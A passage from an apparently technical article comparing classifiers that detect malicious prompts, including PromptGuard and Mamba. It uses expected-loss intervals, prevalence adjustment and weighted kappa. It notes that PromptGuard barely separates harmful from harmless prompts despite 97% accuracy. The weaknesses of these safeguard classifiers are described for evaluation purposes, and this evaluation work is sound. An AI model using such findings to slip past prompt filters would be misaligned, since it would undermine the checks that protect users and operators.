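| 2 | 32 | −4 to 68 | 10 to 54 |
| 5 | −16 | −82 to 50 | −58 to 26 |
| 10 | −96 | −221 to 29 | −176 to −16 |
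| 20 | −256 | −501 to −11 | −413 to −99 |

The first row is McNemar's comparison expressed as an interval. Assuming independent errors, B is clearly better if a miss is about as bad as a false alarm, and A is clearly better if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. The test set is too small to decide for a team that considers a miss 5 or 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and a p-value for accuracy doesn't show this.

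The evaluator can also calculate the interval for a service with a different prevalence. To do this, the evaluator multiplies the difference in false-alarm rates by q, subtracts k × p times the difference in sensitivity, and combines the two standard errors using the same weights. At 1% prevalence, if one miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, A's loss per 1,000 items is 30 higher than B's, with an interval from −9 to 70 if errors are independent. The ranking has reversed, but the result is no longer clear because the interval includes zero.

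Comparing Mamba with PromptGuard shows how much prevalence can matter. On their test set, which is 97% malicious, PromptGuard has the lower loss if a miss is worse than about 0.7 false alarms. If 1% of prompts were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be worse than about 2,300 false alarms for PromptGuard to have the lower loss. That figure is based on only 100 benign prompts, all from one source, but no plausible sampling error would make PromptGuard a sensible choice for ordinary traffic.

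### Where weighted kappa still adds something

The interval for expected loss is a more direct way to choose between two classifiers when their cut-offs are fixed and the loss from each type of error is known, because weighted kappa can favour the one with the higher expected loss. Kappa is more useful for showing whether a classifier distinguishes harmful items from harmless ones at all. PromptGuard, for example, has a kappa near zero because it fails to do this, even though its accuracy is 97%. J also shows such failures, but it doesn't let the evaluator set the relative weight of the two errors independently of prevalence.

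An evaluator can also use kappa to compare each classifier's agreement with the annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other on the same items. Kappa between two annotators doesn't require treating either one as correct, whereas sensitivity and J do. The evaluator should use c = 0.5 for this comparison, because at other weights swapping the two raters also swaps misses and false alarms, which can change kappa.

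The full curve of κ(c) can also explain why other scores disagree. B has the higher F1 and A has the higher balanced accuracy. The curves show that these two scores imply different weights, and that the lead changes at 1.87 false alarms per miss.
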